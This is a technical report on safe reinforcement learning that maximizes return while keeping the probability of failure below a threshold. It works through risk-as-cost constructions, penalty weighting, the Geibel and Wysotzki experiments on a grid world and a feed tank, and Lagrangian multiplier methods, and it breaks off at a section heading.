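# Safe reinforcement learning under a risk threshold: maximizing return while limiting the probability of failure

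## The problem: the highest return within a limit on the probability of failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize expected return in problems where the system must perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, in later use, or both.

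In one safe reinforcement learning problem, a user sets the highest probability of failure they will accept, such as one in twenty, and the learner looks for the behavior with the highest return within that limit. The problem originated in reservoir management and process control, and it now also arises in training walking and flying robots. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), which reports training a humanoid and a small drone, gives the typical requirement that the probability of hitting an obstacle at any time during an episode must stay below a prescribed value.

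### States, actions, policies and return

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) motivates the problem with the example of a robot that explores unknown terrain for natural resources until serious damage ends the mission.

The robot's state is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, including its position, the slope under its wheels, and the charge in its battery. At each step it takes an action, such as driving a meter north. Because the ground is loose, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, each with some probability. The robot then receives a reward, a number that is positive when it picks up a useful sample. States, actions, transition probabilities, and rewards together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend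 only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state; a randomized one gives probabilities and draws from them. One outing of the robot is an episode, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, often with later rewards counted for less:

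R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a sample worth 10 that the robot reaches five steps from now adds about 5.9 to the return. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Two outings under the same policy can earn different returns by chance, so ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average, called the expected return.

That objective penalizes a fall into the ravine only because the robot can collect no more samples, which lowers the average return a little. In a small experiment in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005), an agent moved about a six-by-six grid with dangerous squares along two edges. It slipped in an unintended direction 21 percent of the time and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The policy that maximized expected return scored 0.46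 on average across starting squares, against 0.442 for the policy that minimized danger. But it raised the probability of ending on a dangerous square above the chosen limit of 0.13 from two of the starting squares.

### Failure states and the limit

The designer marks out a set of failure states that the robot must avoid, so that a fall is not treated as just a low return. Geibel and Wysotzki call these error states, and Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, calls them fatal states. Reaching a failure state ends the episode. Brázdil and colleagues model this by making each failure state a sink, which the robot never leaves and where it receives no reward.

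The risk of a policy is then

ρ(π) = the probability that the robot, starting from its initial state and following π, ever reaches a failure state.

That definition counts a failure at any point in an episode, so risk accumulates with each decision. The humanoid policies that Mestres and colleagues trained issue 50 commands a second in ten-second episodes, which makes 500 decisions per episode. If each decision carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of failure, the risk of the episode would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. Over 50,000 decisions, it would exceed 99 percent. A limit on risk therefore means little unless we specify when an episode ends. Mestres and colleagues fix the number of steps. Geibel and Wysotzki also allow harmless end states, such as the robot's return to base, after which it can no longer fail.

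With a threshold δ from the user, the problem is to

maximize E[R] over all policies π, subject to ρ(π) ≤ δ.

This report writes the threshold as δ, though some papers use ω, Δ or ξ. The goal is to maximize return while keeping the probability of failure at or below δ, rather than to make that probability as small as possible. A robot that stays parked at base has almost no risk of failure, but it collects no samples. The best policy may take as much risk as the threshold allows.

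A policy is feasible if it keeps the probability of failure within the limit, but there may be no feasible policy. Geibel and Wysotzki encountered this problem when controlling a chemical feed tank whose level and concentrations had to stay inside set ranges. The lowest risk their learner attained was 0.062, so it could not have met a limit of 0.05. The attainable risk depends on what a policy can observe as well as on the physics, and they expected that giving the controller more measurements would lower it. When no policy is feasible, Brázdil and colleagues choose the policy with the highest expected payoff among those that attain the lowest achievable risk.

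Geibel and Wysotzki allow the limit to apply from every starting state of interest or from one designated start. With several starts, there may be no fixed deterministic policy that is best for all of them, so the single start is simpler. The prospecting robot is a single-start case because it always sets out from the same base.

### Turning the probability into a cost

Reinforcement learning algorithms are good at estimating expected sums, and Geibel and Wysotzki show how to express the probability of ever reaching a failure state as one. They add an artificial state to the model. Every episode moves there after it ends, whether or not it failed, and stays there. In addition to the reward, they define a cost that equals 1 on the transition from a failure state to the artificial state and 0 on every other transition.

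Add up this cost over an episode, with no discounting. If the robot fell into the ravine, the total is 1, because the robot passes through that transition exactly once. If it got home, the total is 0. No other total is possible. The expectation of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

expected total cost of π = 1 × ρ(π) + 0 × (1 − ρ(π)) = ρ(π).

If each failure counts as 1 and 50 of 1,000 outings end in the ravine, the total is 50 and the average per outing is 0.05, which is also the fraction that failed. Geibel and Wysotzki add the 1 when the agent leaves the failure state rather than when it enters, so that an episode that begins in a failure state also has a total of 1, equal to its risk.

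Risk now follows the same one-step recursion as return, so a learner can update its estimate of risk after every step, just as it updates its estimate of future reward. Suppose the robot has a 0.02 chance of falling as it drives along a ledge, and otherwise reaches a spot from which its policy has a risk of 0.03. The risk of driving along the ledge is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0494.

One easily missed detail of the construction is that it does not discount the cost. Suppose a policy falls in 10 percent of outings, always at step 20, and the cost is discounted by a factor γ of 0.95 per step. Each fall then counts for about 0.36, so the expected cost is 0.036, and the policy passes a limit of 0.05 with twice the permitted risk. Geibel and Wysotzki interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the task stops at any step for unrelated reasons. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*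 (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), which rebuilds the same construction for modern algorithms, treats the discounted constraint as a weighted average of failure probabilities over longer and longer horizons. Both interpretations give early failures more weight than late ones, whereas a 5 percent limit on the chance of ever failing weights them equally.

The cost of failure is also incurred only once per episode. If the robot can enter and leave a hazard at a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the expected total is the expected number of unsafe steps, so one outing with twenty unsafe steps counts as much as twenty outings with one each. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) proves that this total is only an upper bound on the probability of failure, and Mestres and colleagues point out that limiting the total is not equivalent to limiting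 the probability. For hazards that do not end the episode, *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) adds one bit to the state to record whether a failure has already happened, so that only the first failure incurs the cost.

### A constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process has one reward to maximize and one or more costs whose expected totals must stay under given limits. The risk-constrained problem fits this well-studied framework once risk is expressed as an expected total cost, and Brázdil and colleagues describe it as a special case. Later papers usually credit the framework to Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which is about a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput.

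In a constrained Markov decision process, an expected cost is linear in the frequencies with which a policy visits each pair of state and action (Lu and Yi, 2026, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*). When the transition probabilities are known, linear programming, a standard optimization method, can therefore find the best policy efficiently. However, that policy may have to choose actions at random, which for the robot would mean mixing routes.

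The general family gives a weaker guarantee than the failure-state version. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains the framework with a process that must stay below a maximum temperature. Overheating incurs a cost, and the expected total cost must stay under a threshold. The survey calls the result statistical safety, because the constraint holds on average over many episodes and does not rule out individual violations. Lu and Yi add that a limit on an average may fail to control rare, very costly episodes. For example, an average cost of 1 can come from a cost of 1 on every outing or from a cost of 100 on one outing in a hundred. This problem does not arise in the failure-state version, where the total cost can only be 0 or 1 and its average is the probability of failure. Even there, with δ = 0.05, the constraint still holds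 if one outing in twenty ends in the ravine.

Wachi and colleagues compare seven constraint formulations. The joint chance constraint matches this problem because it limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. They consider it quite hard to solve directly and note that most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. When failure ends the episode, the once-only charge expresses this constraint exactly.

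### Other things called risk

In this literature, "risk" often means something other than the probability of failure. In finance it tends to mean variance, or how widely returns scatter around their average, and Wachi and colleagues mention a formulation that limits the variance of the return and suits financial applications. García and Fernández group the variance of the return and the probability of entering an error state under the risk-sensitive criterion, although a policy can be low on one measure and high on the other.

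A policy's return can have no variance while its risk of failure is very large, as Geibel and Wysotzki's feed tank shows. In the simpler version, the tank takes in a random inflow and feeds a distillation column that runs best on an outflow of exactly 0.8. The reward at each of 16 steps is minus the squared deviation from 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4, and leaving the range from 0.25 to 0.75 is a failure. A policy that always sets the outflow to 0.8 has a return of zero in every episode, which is the highest possible return. But the average inflow starts at 1.8, more than double the outflow. With average inflows, the level reaches 0.74 after four steps, just below the upper limit. Given the spread and correlation of the inflows in the experiment, the probability that the level is above the limit at that step is about 30 percent.

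Geibel and Wysotzki also ran an existing risk-averse learning method on the tank, with a parameter that ranges from risk-seeking to risk-averse. Changing the parameter made no difference because the method found the constant outflow, whose best and worst returns are the same, so there was no variation in returns to avoid.

The same policy looks ideal by the worst-case criterion, which ranks policies by the lowest return they could produce. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst case of 44 + 2γ, while another has an expected return and a worst case of 310 + 2γ. Many people would give up 1 in expected return for the better worst case. But the criterion ignores how likely the worst case is. Beside the ravine, where any route might end in a fall, a route that falls once in ten outings and one that falls once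 in a hundred can have the same worst case. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, every policy had the same worst case. García and Fernández also report that a learner built on this criterion was extremely pessimistic in a simulated cliff world.

A third idea of risk is falling below a target. *R2L* (2025) aims to maximize the probability that the return exceeds a given threshold. It applies this to routing, where the traveler wants the best chance of arriving within a time budget rather than the shortest average journey. This probability is still about the return, so a robot can beat the target and still fail. For example, if the target is 7 units of samples, a robot that collects 8 and then falls on the way home has beaten it, while a robot that comes home intact with 6 has missed it.

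### Three routes past the ravine

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example with round numbers. The robot can reach its prospecting site by three routes. The shortest follows the rim of the ravine and leaves the most time for collecting samples, while the longest stays well away from the ravine. Each route's expected return already accounts for the samples lost when the robot falls.

| Route | Expected return | Risk |
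|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 7.5 | 0.05 |
| Long | 6 | 0.01 |

The user sets δ = 0.05. On a plot with risk on the horizontal axis and expected return on the vertical axis, the long route is at the lower left, the short route is at the upper right, and the middle route is between them, slightly below the straight line that joins them. The limit is a vertical line at 0.05. The short route is to the right of the limit, so it is ruled out regardless of its return. The long route uses only a fifth of the permitted risk. The middle route is exactly at the limit, which the constraint allows. The best single route within the limit is therefore the middle one, with an expected return of 7.5.

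With only three known routes, the best one can be read from the table. A learner has far too many policies to list and must estimate both numbers from experience, and researchers have approached this in four ways. The designer can set a fixed penalty for failure and let the learner maximize return minus the penalty. An algorithm can instead adjust the penalty as it learns, raising it when the policy is too risky and lowering it when the risk is below the limit, in which case the penalty is a Lagrange multiplier. Other methods constrain the failure probability itself, including when unsafe states do not end the episode and an expected cost would miscount them. Planning methods treat δ as a risk budget, which they divide among the possible futures and update after each step. The approaches differ on whether every limit has a matching penalty (for example, whether any penalty would make the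 middle route the best choice) and on whether people can more sensibly specify a penalty for failure or a limit on its probability. They also differ on whether the limit holds while the robot is still learning, when its falls are just as real, and on how anyone could confirm that the risk is as small as reported.

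## Putting a price on failure: weighted objectives

One way to handle a limit on risk is to drop it and charge for failure instead. The designer picks a price c, and the learner maximizes a single number:

E[R] − c × ρ(π)

This is the expected return minus the price times the risk. At a price of 20, the short route past the ravine scores 10 − 20 × 0.10 = 8, the middle route scores 6.5 and the long route 5.8, so the robot takes the short route. At a price of 100, the scores are 0, 2.5 and 5, so it takes the long route. The objective does not include the threshold δ, so a user who accepts a risk of 0.05 must search for a price whose best policy stays within it. Some policies, including the middle route, are not the best choice at any price.

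### The case for a single objective

Penalizing failure in the objective leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Risk, ρ(π), is the expected total of a signal that equals 1 at failure and 0 otherwise, so subtracting c × ρ(π) from an undiscounted expected return has the same effect as subtracting c from the reward whenever the robot fails. The designer changes one term of the reward function and can then use any algorithm that maximizes expected return, whether it stores its estimates in a table or a neural network.

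Robot builders routinely include failure as a weighted penalty in the training objective. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid climbs ladders and replaces a light bulb, includes a stepladder task where a fall ends the episode and incurs a penalty of 200. Height gain and success each have a weight of 500, while swaying and wobbling have weights of 0.5 and 0.05. If the robot receives the 500 success bonus once, 5 extra percentage points of fall risk cancel out 2 extra points of success probability, since each changes the expected reward by 10. These weights alone can't be used to tell how often the trained robot will fall. Mestres and colleagues, who work with the same model of humanoid, instead make the risk limit a constraint in the training problem.

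A weighted penalty for failure also suits dynamic programming, the standard method for computing a best policy when the transition probabilities are known. Dynamic programming works backward from the last step, choosing the best action in each state separately, given the results for later steps. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, ask which penalties on the probability of failure allow this. They require the penalty on the average risk of the next states to equal the average of the penalties on those states' risks. A penalty proportional to risk satisfies this, and they suspect that only straight-line penalties do.

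Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a position with a risk of 0.02 or to one with a risk of 0.08. The average risk is 0.05. If risk is given a weight of 100, the penalty for the average risk is 5, and the average of the separate penalties, 2 and 8, is also 5. The robot can therefore work out its best action at each position without considering the other. A hard limit of 0.05 amounts to a penalty of zero up to the limit and an infinite penalty above it. The penalty for the average risk is then zero, but the average of the separate penalties is infinite. Whether the robot may accept a risk of 0.08 at the second position depends on how safe it would have been at the first, and a calculation that takes one position at a time leaves that out. Wang and Gros recover an exact solution by adding to the state a function that records how likely the system is to have reached each position without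 failing, which makes the state space much more complicated.

A weighted objective does not require randomized policies either. If the problem has finitely many states and return and risk use the same discount factor, an optimal deterministic policy exists, because choosing randomly between two actions can do no better than always taking the better one. This matters to the people who run the policy. According to Sniedovich and Nielsen (1983), in *Reliability constrained reservoir control problems*, water planners are unlikely to accept strategies that choose releases at random, because they usually understand probabilities as frequencies. Randomized strategies were still useful as a benchmark, since they give an upper bound on what a deterministic heuristic could achieve.

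*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the strongest theoretical result in favor of penalties. It considers systems without randomness, such as a robot whose every action has a known outcome. The result applies when the system starts inside the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. The paper proves that there is then always a finite penalty under which the best controller is also the best among all controllers that never fail, and that this holds for every larger penalty too.

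Suppose, for example, that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.95, so that no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Suppose also that a robot that leaves the kernel always crashes within ten steps. A penalty p at the crash then counts for at least 0.95¹⁰ × p, or about 0.6p, when the robot leaves. If p exceeds about 33.4, the rewards the robot collects before crashing can't make up for the penalty, whereas staying in the kernel never gives a negative return. The best controller then never incurs the penalty, so the designer only needs to choose one that is high enough, and its exact size doesn't matter.

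Massiani and colleagues wrote partly to explain why engineers often got good results with penalties on real systems, while theorists had treated penalties as a mere heuristic. They cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated navigation tasks, in which penalty methods found useful policies that met the constraints and outperformed constrained policy optimization, an algorithm designed for constrained problems.

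Their theorem applies to deterministic environments with a failure limit of zero, but the prospecting robot's environment is random and its limit is above zero. On loose ground every route carries some risk, so the penalty lowers the expected return of every route, and its size still affects which one the robot chooses. Raising the penalty from 20 to 100 moves the robot from a route with twice the permitted risk to one with a fifth of the permitted risk. Wang and Gros argue for constraining the probability directly because high penalties may produce very conservative policies, low ones may produce risky policies, and it is hard to decide how strict to be. Massiani and colleagues warn that even in the deterministic case, an arbitrarily large penalty may cause poor exploration or numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, though it is often impossible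 to compute.

### Reliability limits in reservoirs and chemical plants

Engineers were searching for the right penalty for failure decades before reinforcement learning researchers took up the problem. A reservoir operator has to decide how much water to release without knowing how much will flow in. Askew (1974), in *Optimum Reservoir Operating Policies and the Imposition of a Reliability Constraint*, showed that the release policies with the highest expected net benefit in dollars could have a significant probability of failure. He proposed imposing a fixed penalty for each failure, deriving a new policy by dynamic programming, and estimating its probability of failure by simulation.

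Askew (1974), in *Chance‐constrained dynamic programing and the optimization of water resource systems*, found the best penalty within the dynamic program itself by trying successive values, which required only minor additions to the program. He applied the procedure to four water systems. Later learning algorithms follow the same loop of setting a penalty, finding the best policy for it, measuring the risk and trying another penalty.

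Wang and Gros call this approach heuristic and note that it handled only sums of the failure probabilities at individual time steps. Such a sum counts a reservoir that runs dry in three periods as three failures. By their account, L. A. Rossman gave Askew's formulation a firmer basis in 1977 using Lagrangian duality, the mathematical theory of replacing constraints with weighted penalties. Rossman also pointed out that there was no clear way to limit the probability of any failure over the whole period of operation, because that probability is not a simple sum over time steps. It does become a sum if the first failure ends the episode, as in the failure-state construction, because each episode can then contribute at most one failure. Sniedovich (1979), in *Reliability‐constrained reservoir control problems*, developed a dynamic programming procedure for reliability limits that apply over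 a reservoir's entire life.

*Optimal operation of distillation processes under uncertain inflows* (Li, Wendt and colleagues, 2002) studies the feed tank on which Geibel and Wysotzki later tested their learner. Its optimizer planned the smoothest outflow that would keep the tank level in range with a set probability, and it constrained that probability directly, without a penalty. Li and colleagues tried the resulting operating policies on a real pilot column.

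### Two tables and one weight

Geibel had already proposed in 2001 to solve the bounded-risk problem by weighting return against risk and adjusting the weight. The full algorithm in Geibel and Wysotzki puts the weight, written ξ, on the return:

V_ξ(x) = ξ V(x) − ρ(x)

V(x) is the expected return from state x, and ρ(x) is the risk from that state. When ξ, the weight on return, is 0, only risk counts, and return dominates as ξ grows. Similar weighting was used earlier in portfolio theory, where Harry Markowitz and others subtracted a multiple of the variance from the expected return.

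The algorithm extends Q-learning, which keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. The entry Q(x, u) estimates the return from taking action u in state x and following the policy afterward. Geibel and Wysotzki add a second table, Q̄(x, u), which estimates the risk of the same choice. The greedy action in each state maximizes ξQ − Q̄, and ties go to the action with the higher estimated return.

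After each step, the learner has seen a state x, an action u, a reward r, a failure cost r̄ of 0 or 1, and a next state x′. It finds the greedy action u* in x′ and moves both tables a little toward what it has just observed:

Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) Q(x, u) + α [r + γ Q(x′, u*)]

Q̄(x, u) ← (1 − α) Q̄(x, u) + α [r̄ + γ̄ Q̄(x′, u*)]

The learning rate α sets the size of each update. The two discount factors can differ, but the second table holds the true probability of failure only if γ̄ = 1.

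Suppose the robot has just driven along the ledge, earned a reward of 1, and reached a spot where it can go on or turn back. Its tables give a return of 5 and a risk of 0.08 for going on, and a return of 3 and a risk of 0.01 for turning back. With ξ = 0.02, going on scores 0.02 × 5 − 0.08 = 0.02 and turning back scores 0.02 × 3 − 0.01 = 0.05, so turning back is the greedy action. Let α = 0.1, with no discounting, and let the old entries for driving along the ledge be 5 for return and 0.06 for risk. The new entries are then

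return: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 4.9

risk: 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.01) = 0.055

Both updates use the entries for turning back. If each update instead used the best action in its own table, the first table would hold the return of a risky policy and the second the risk of a cautious one, and no single policy would have both.

Updates like these find a policy for one value of ξ, so an outer search is used to choose ξ. The search begins at ξ = 0, where the learner approximates the policy with the lowest risk. If even that policy exceeds the threshold δ, the user learns at the outset that the limit cannot be met. Otherwise the algorithm raises ξ by a small step, resets the learning rate to 1, and continues training from its existing tables until the greedy policy settles. It repeats these steps until the risk from some starting state of interest exceeds δ. The search aims to give return as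 much influence as the limit permits while requiring the user to specify only the threshold.

On the feed tank, the learned policies varied enough with ξ that the largest permissible weight did not always give the best policy. Geibel and Wysotzki got better results by picking the weight with the highest return among all those they had tried that kept the risk below the limit.

### When the weight is a penalty

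Dividing the weighted objective by ξ does not change which policy is best, as long as ξ is above zero:

V(x) − (1/ξ) ρ(x)

A weight of ξ is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for failure. At the fork beyond the ledge, going on earns 2 more than turning back and adds 0.07 to the risk. The greedy choice changes at a penalty of 2/0.07, or about 28.6, where ξ = 0.035. Raising ξ from zero is the same as starting with an unlimited penalty and gradually lowering it.

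A fixed penalty in the reward function reproduces the weighted objective only if return and risk have the same discount factor. The two sums then combine into one sum of rewards, r − r̄/ξ, that an ordinary learner can maximize. Geibel and Wysotzki state that, in this case, the weighted problem and the problem with a penalty of 1/ξ have the same optimal deterministic policies. This applies to the feed tank, where they discount neither return nor risk.

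The equivalence no longer holds when the return is discounted and the risk is not. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.64, the weighted objective treats a failure at any step as a loss of 1/0.64, or about 1.56, in return. If the designer instead subtracts 1.56 from the reward at failure, a failure at step 20 reduces the discounted return by only 0.19. A fixed penalty in the reward therefore cannot give both early and late failures their full weight.

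Discounting rewards but not failures also changes the best policy. Viewed from the start of an episode, a reward at step 10 counts for about 35 percent of its full value, while a failure at that step counts in full. The effective weight on failure therefore rises from 1.56 to about 4.5. The best plan from the start becomes more cautious as the episode goes on, but a fixed policy must act the same way whenever it visits a given state. This is why the learner can oscillate, since changing the action in one state can remove the reason for the action chosen in another, and why Geibel and Wysotzki could not guarantee that it converges.

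### A six-by-six grid

The grid world of Geibel and Wysotzki shows how the search changes a policy. Dangerous squares fill the left column and the bottom row, leaving 25 other squares. One goal is one step diagonally in from the bottom-left corner, and the other is in the top-right corner, away from the danger. Reaching either goal gives a reward of 1. Because the return is discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the agent does better by heading for the nearer goal, which from much of the grid means moving toward the dangerous squares.

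At ξ = 0, the policy sends the agent to the dangerous goal only from the two squares beside it. From everywhere else, the agent makes the longer trip to the safe corner. At ξ = 4, which gives the highest return, the policy sends the agent toward the dangerous goal from nine squares. Two of these, each three steps from the goal along a dangerous edge, exceed the risk limit of 0.13. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64, where the policy sends the agent toward the dangerous goal from five squares, excluding those two. All 25 squares are within the limit under this policy.

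The average returns at the two extremes differed by only about 4 percent. The grid therefore illustrates well how the search moves between caution and reward, but it is a weak test of how much return the search can preserve.

The main experiment also falls outside the conditions for the penalty equivalence because it discounted return but not risk. The learner still converged, which Geibel and Wysotzki attribute to the learning rate declining toward zero. They then repeated the run with discounted risk in the updates, but still used the true risk to decide when to stop, and got the same policy. In that second version, ξ = 0.64 corresponds to a penalty of about 1.56 for falling off the edge, a little more than one and a half times the reward for reaching a goal.

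### The feed tank

The tank is a harder problem because its level varies continuously, and a table cannot hold an entry for every level. Geibel and Wysotzki used neural networks instead of a table to estimate return and risk. At each step, the controller picks one of 21 outflows between 0.55 and 1.05.

A steady outflow of 0.8, the ideal for the column, risks pushing the tank level past either its upper or lower limit. With average inflows, the level first rises almost to the upper limit. The inflow then drops to 0.2 in the middle of the episode, and the level falls to 0.32 after fourteen steps, close to the lower limit of 0.25. A controller has to release extra water early if the tank is filling fast and hold some back later if it is emptying fast. Inflows at neighboring steps have a correlation of 0.95, so an unusually high inflow at the start of a run tends to persist.

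Geibel and Wysotzki trained two versions of the controller. With feedback, the controller observes the time and the current level before choosing an outflow. Without feedback, it receives only the time and its own past actions, so it learns a fixed list of 16 outflows that it follows regardless of what happens in the tank. They did 10 learning runs for each version and estimated the risk and return of each learned policy from 1,000 test episodes. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow over an episode, where smaller is better, for two reliability requirements. At 90 percent reliability, δ is 0.10.

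| Controller | Observes the level? | 80% reliability | 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer of Li and colleagues | No | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, without feedback | No | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, with feedback | Yes | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

At 90 percent reliability, the learner with feedback had less than half the squared deviation of the earlier optimizer. Its outflow typically missed the target of 0.8 by about 0.035 per step, compared with 0.055 for the optimizer and 0.062 for the learner without feedback.

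That comparison favors the learner with feedback, because the optimizer of Li and colleagues commits to its outflows before the episode begins and must leave room for every inflow that might plausibly occur. The learner can respond to how quickly the tank is filling, so it departs from 0.8 only when it needs to. Much of its advantage may come from this extra information rather than from how it weights return against risk. An optimizer can also use feedback by solving its problem again at each step from the current level, but Geibel and Wysotzki did not test one that did.

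The fair comparison is between the two controllers that plan without feedback. The learner did better than the optimizer at 80 percent reliability but worse at 90 percent. It also had more trouble reaching very low risk. Its best reliability averaged 0.99, compared with 0.999 for the optimizer and 1.0 for the learner with feedback. These estimates are somewhat noisy, since 1,000 tests of a policy with a true risk of 0.10 typically estimate its risk with an error of about 0.01.

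When the controller with feedback also received the tank levels from the two previous steps, its weighted score improved for most values of ξ, as one would expect when past inflows predict future ones. But each added variable makes the networks harder to train. The learner without feedback had to handle up to 15 past actions, which may partly explain its poorer results.

The main advantage of learning is that it requires few assumptions. The optimizer's solution depends on linear dynamics and inflows that follow a bell curve. Geibel and Wysotzki also tested their algorithm on a version of the tank that violates both assumptions, in which the concentrations of two substances must also stay within range. The concentrations respond nonlinearly to the flows and follow a two-peaked distribution, which represents upstream plants that all run high or all run low together. The algorithm still found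 policies covering a wide range of trade-offs between risk and return. The experiment shows that the algorithm works on this version, but not how close it came to the best possible policy, because they had no other method to compare it with.

### Why a variance-based learner missed the danger

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) introduced the risk-averse method that made no difference on the tank. A learner usually updates its estimates using the temporal difference, which is the gap between the return it estimated and the return that its latest step implies. This method transforms the gaps first, so that it can give more weight to returns that are lower than estimated than to those that are higher. When returns vary, this favors policies with fewer bad outcomes.

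In the tank problem, a constant outflow of 0.8 never gives a lower return than expected, so the method had nothing to transform. This holds even if the tank overflows, because Geibel and Wysotzki gave failure states a value of 0, reasoning that the controller could keep choosing 0.8 afterward.

The reward design is therefore part of the explanation. If overflows had been penalized, a constant outflow would have produced a zero return in some episodes and a negative return in others, giving a risk-averse learner something to avoid. The learner would still have needed a penalty for failure, however, and it would have been limiting the variability of the return, which is only loosely related to the probability that the tank overflows.

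### Limits of the search

Geibel and Wysotzki describe their algorithm as a heuristic. For a fixed weight and finitely many states, learning converges to an optimal policy for the weighted problem if return and risk use the same discount factor. If neither is discounted, episodes must also be guaranteed to end, as they are in the tank task with its 16 steps. If return is discounted but risk is not, they conjecture that learning still converges, though perhaps to a suboptimal policy, as long as the system can never return to an earlier state. If it can return, learning may oscillate. In their preliminary experiments, learning tended to move between sensible policies without getting much worse in between, but they had no proof that this holds in general.

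Discounting the risk as well stops the oscillation, but it understates the true risk because late failures count for less. One remedy, used in the second grid experiment, is to keep two estimates of risk. The learner uses the discounted estimate to choose actions, and the search uses the undiscounted one to decide when the limit has been passed, so discounting doesn't distort the stopping rule. However, the learner still gives late failures less weight, so the search may never find a policy that avoids them at a small loss of return.

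Even if learning finds the best policy for each weight, the final policy is in general suboptimal for the original problem, because the search considers only fixed deterministic policies that are best for some weight. Geibel and Wysotzki suspected that letting the weight vary from state to state would yield better policies, but left this for future work.

Neural networks add further problems because they train slowly, give imperfect estimates, and may not converge. The stopping rule relies on the learned estimate of risk, so if that estimate is too low, the search can exceed the risk limit undetected. The method therefore can't guarantee before training that the final policy will respect δ, and a user can only test the policy afterward and count the failures.

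## Letting a multiplier find the price: Lagrangian methods

A user who accepts a 5 percent risk of failure usually doesn't know what penalty would produce that risk. Lagrangian methods take the limit as given and adjust the penalty during training. Geibel and Wysotzki adjusted their weight in an outer search and let the policy settle before each change. A Lagrangian method changes the policy and the penalty together in a single training run.

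The best argument for doing this is that a limit means the same thing in every task, while the effect of a fixed penalty weight varies. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained six simulated robots to move while keeping their average motor torque below 25 percent, so that the motors would last longer. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the ant averaged 16.6 percent and earned a reward of 1,012, compared with 1,313 without a penalty. The swimmer exceeded the limit, averaging 32.8 percent. The half-cheetah averaged 13.9 percent, but its reward fell from 2,990 to −0.4.

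The right penalty also depends on the units of reward. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy within the limit, but makes the penalty that leads to it 10 times as large.

### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian combines the return and the limit in one expression:

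L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(ρ(π) − δ)

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of risk. For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is the weighted objective with a penalty of λ, plus a constant λδ that doesn't affect which policy is best. A policy exactly at the risk limit gets no net penalty, a riskier one is penalized for the excess, and a safer one gets a bonus.

The dual function is the highest value of the Lagrangian at each price:

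g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

With δ = 0.05, the short route past the ravine scores 10 − 0.05λ, the middle route 7.5 and the long route 6 + 0.04λ. At λ = 20 the scores are 9, 7.5 and 6.8, so g is 9. At λ = 100 they are 5, 7.5 and 10, so g is 10. g reaches its minimum of about 7.78 when λ is about 44.4.

A feasible policy never has a positive excess, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its return. The dual function is therefore an upper bound on the return of every feasible policy, and minimizing it over λ gives the tightest bound. Here the bound of 7.78 is slightly above the best single route's return of 7.5. A later section covers randomized policies and ties between routes, which determine whether the two values can be equal.

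To minimize g, an algorithm needs its slope. Where π is the best policy for the current price, the slope is δ − ρ(π). If that policy is too risky, the slope is negative and a higher price lowers g. Moving downhill in steps of size η gives the update rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured risk − δ))

Suppose the multiplier is 20, the robot takes the short route, and it falls in 100 of 1,000 outings. With η = 100, the new multiplier is 20 + 100 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 25. A negative multiplier would reward the robot for falling, so the update takes the maximum with zero. For a general constrained Markov decision process, the measured cost replaces the risk and the cost limit replaces δ.

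The multiplier's final value is zero if the limit does not affect the best policy. If the limit restricts the best policy, the final value is positive and equals the shadow price. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier grows forever. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses these three cases in a system for automated driving, which learns a separate multiplier for each state and treats a state as unsafe when its multiplier exceeds a preset value. On the feed tank, where the lowest risk Geibel and Wysotzki's learner attained was 0.062, a limit of 0.05 would raise λ by at least 0.012η at every update. A multiplier that keeps growing is therefore a sign that the learner may be unable to meet the limit.

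### Why the policy must learn faster than the price moves

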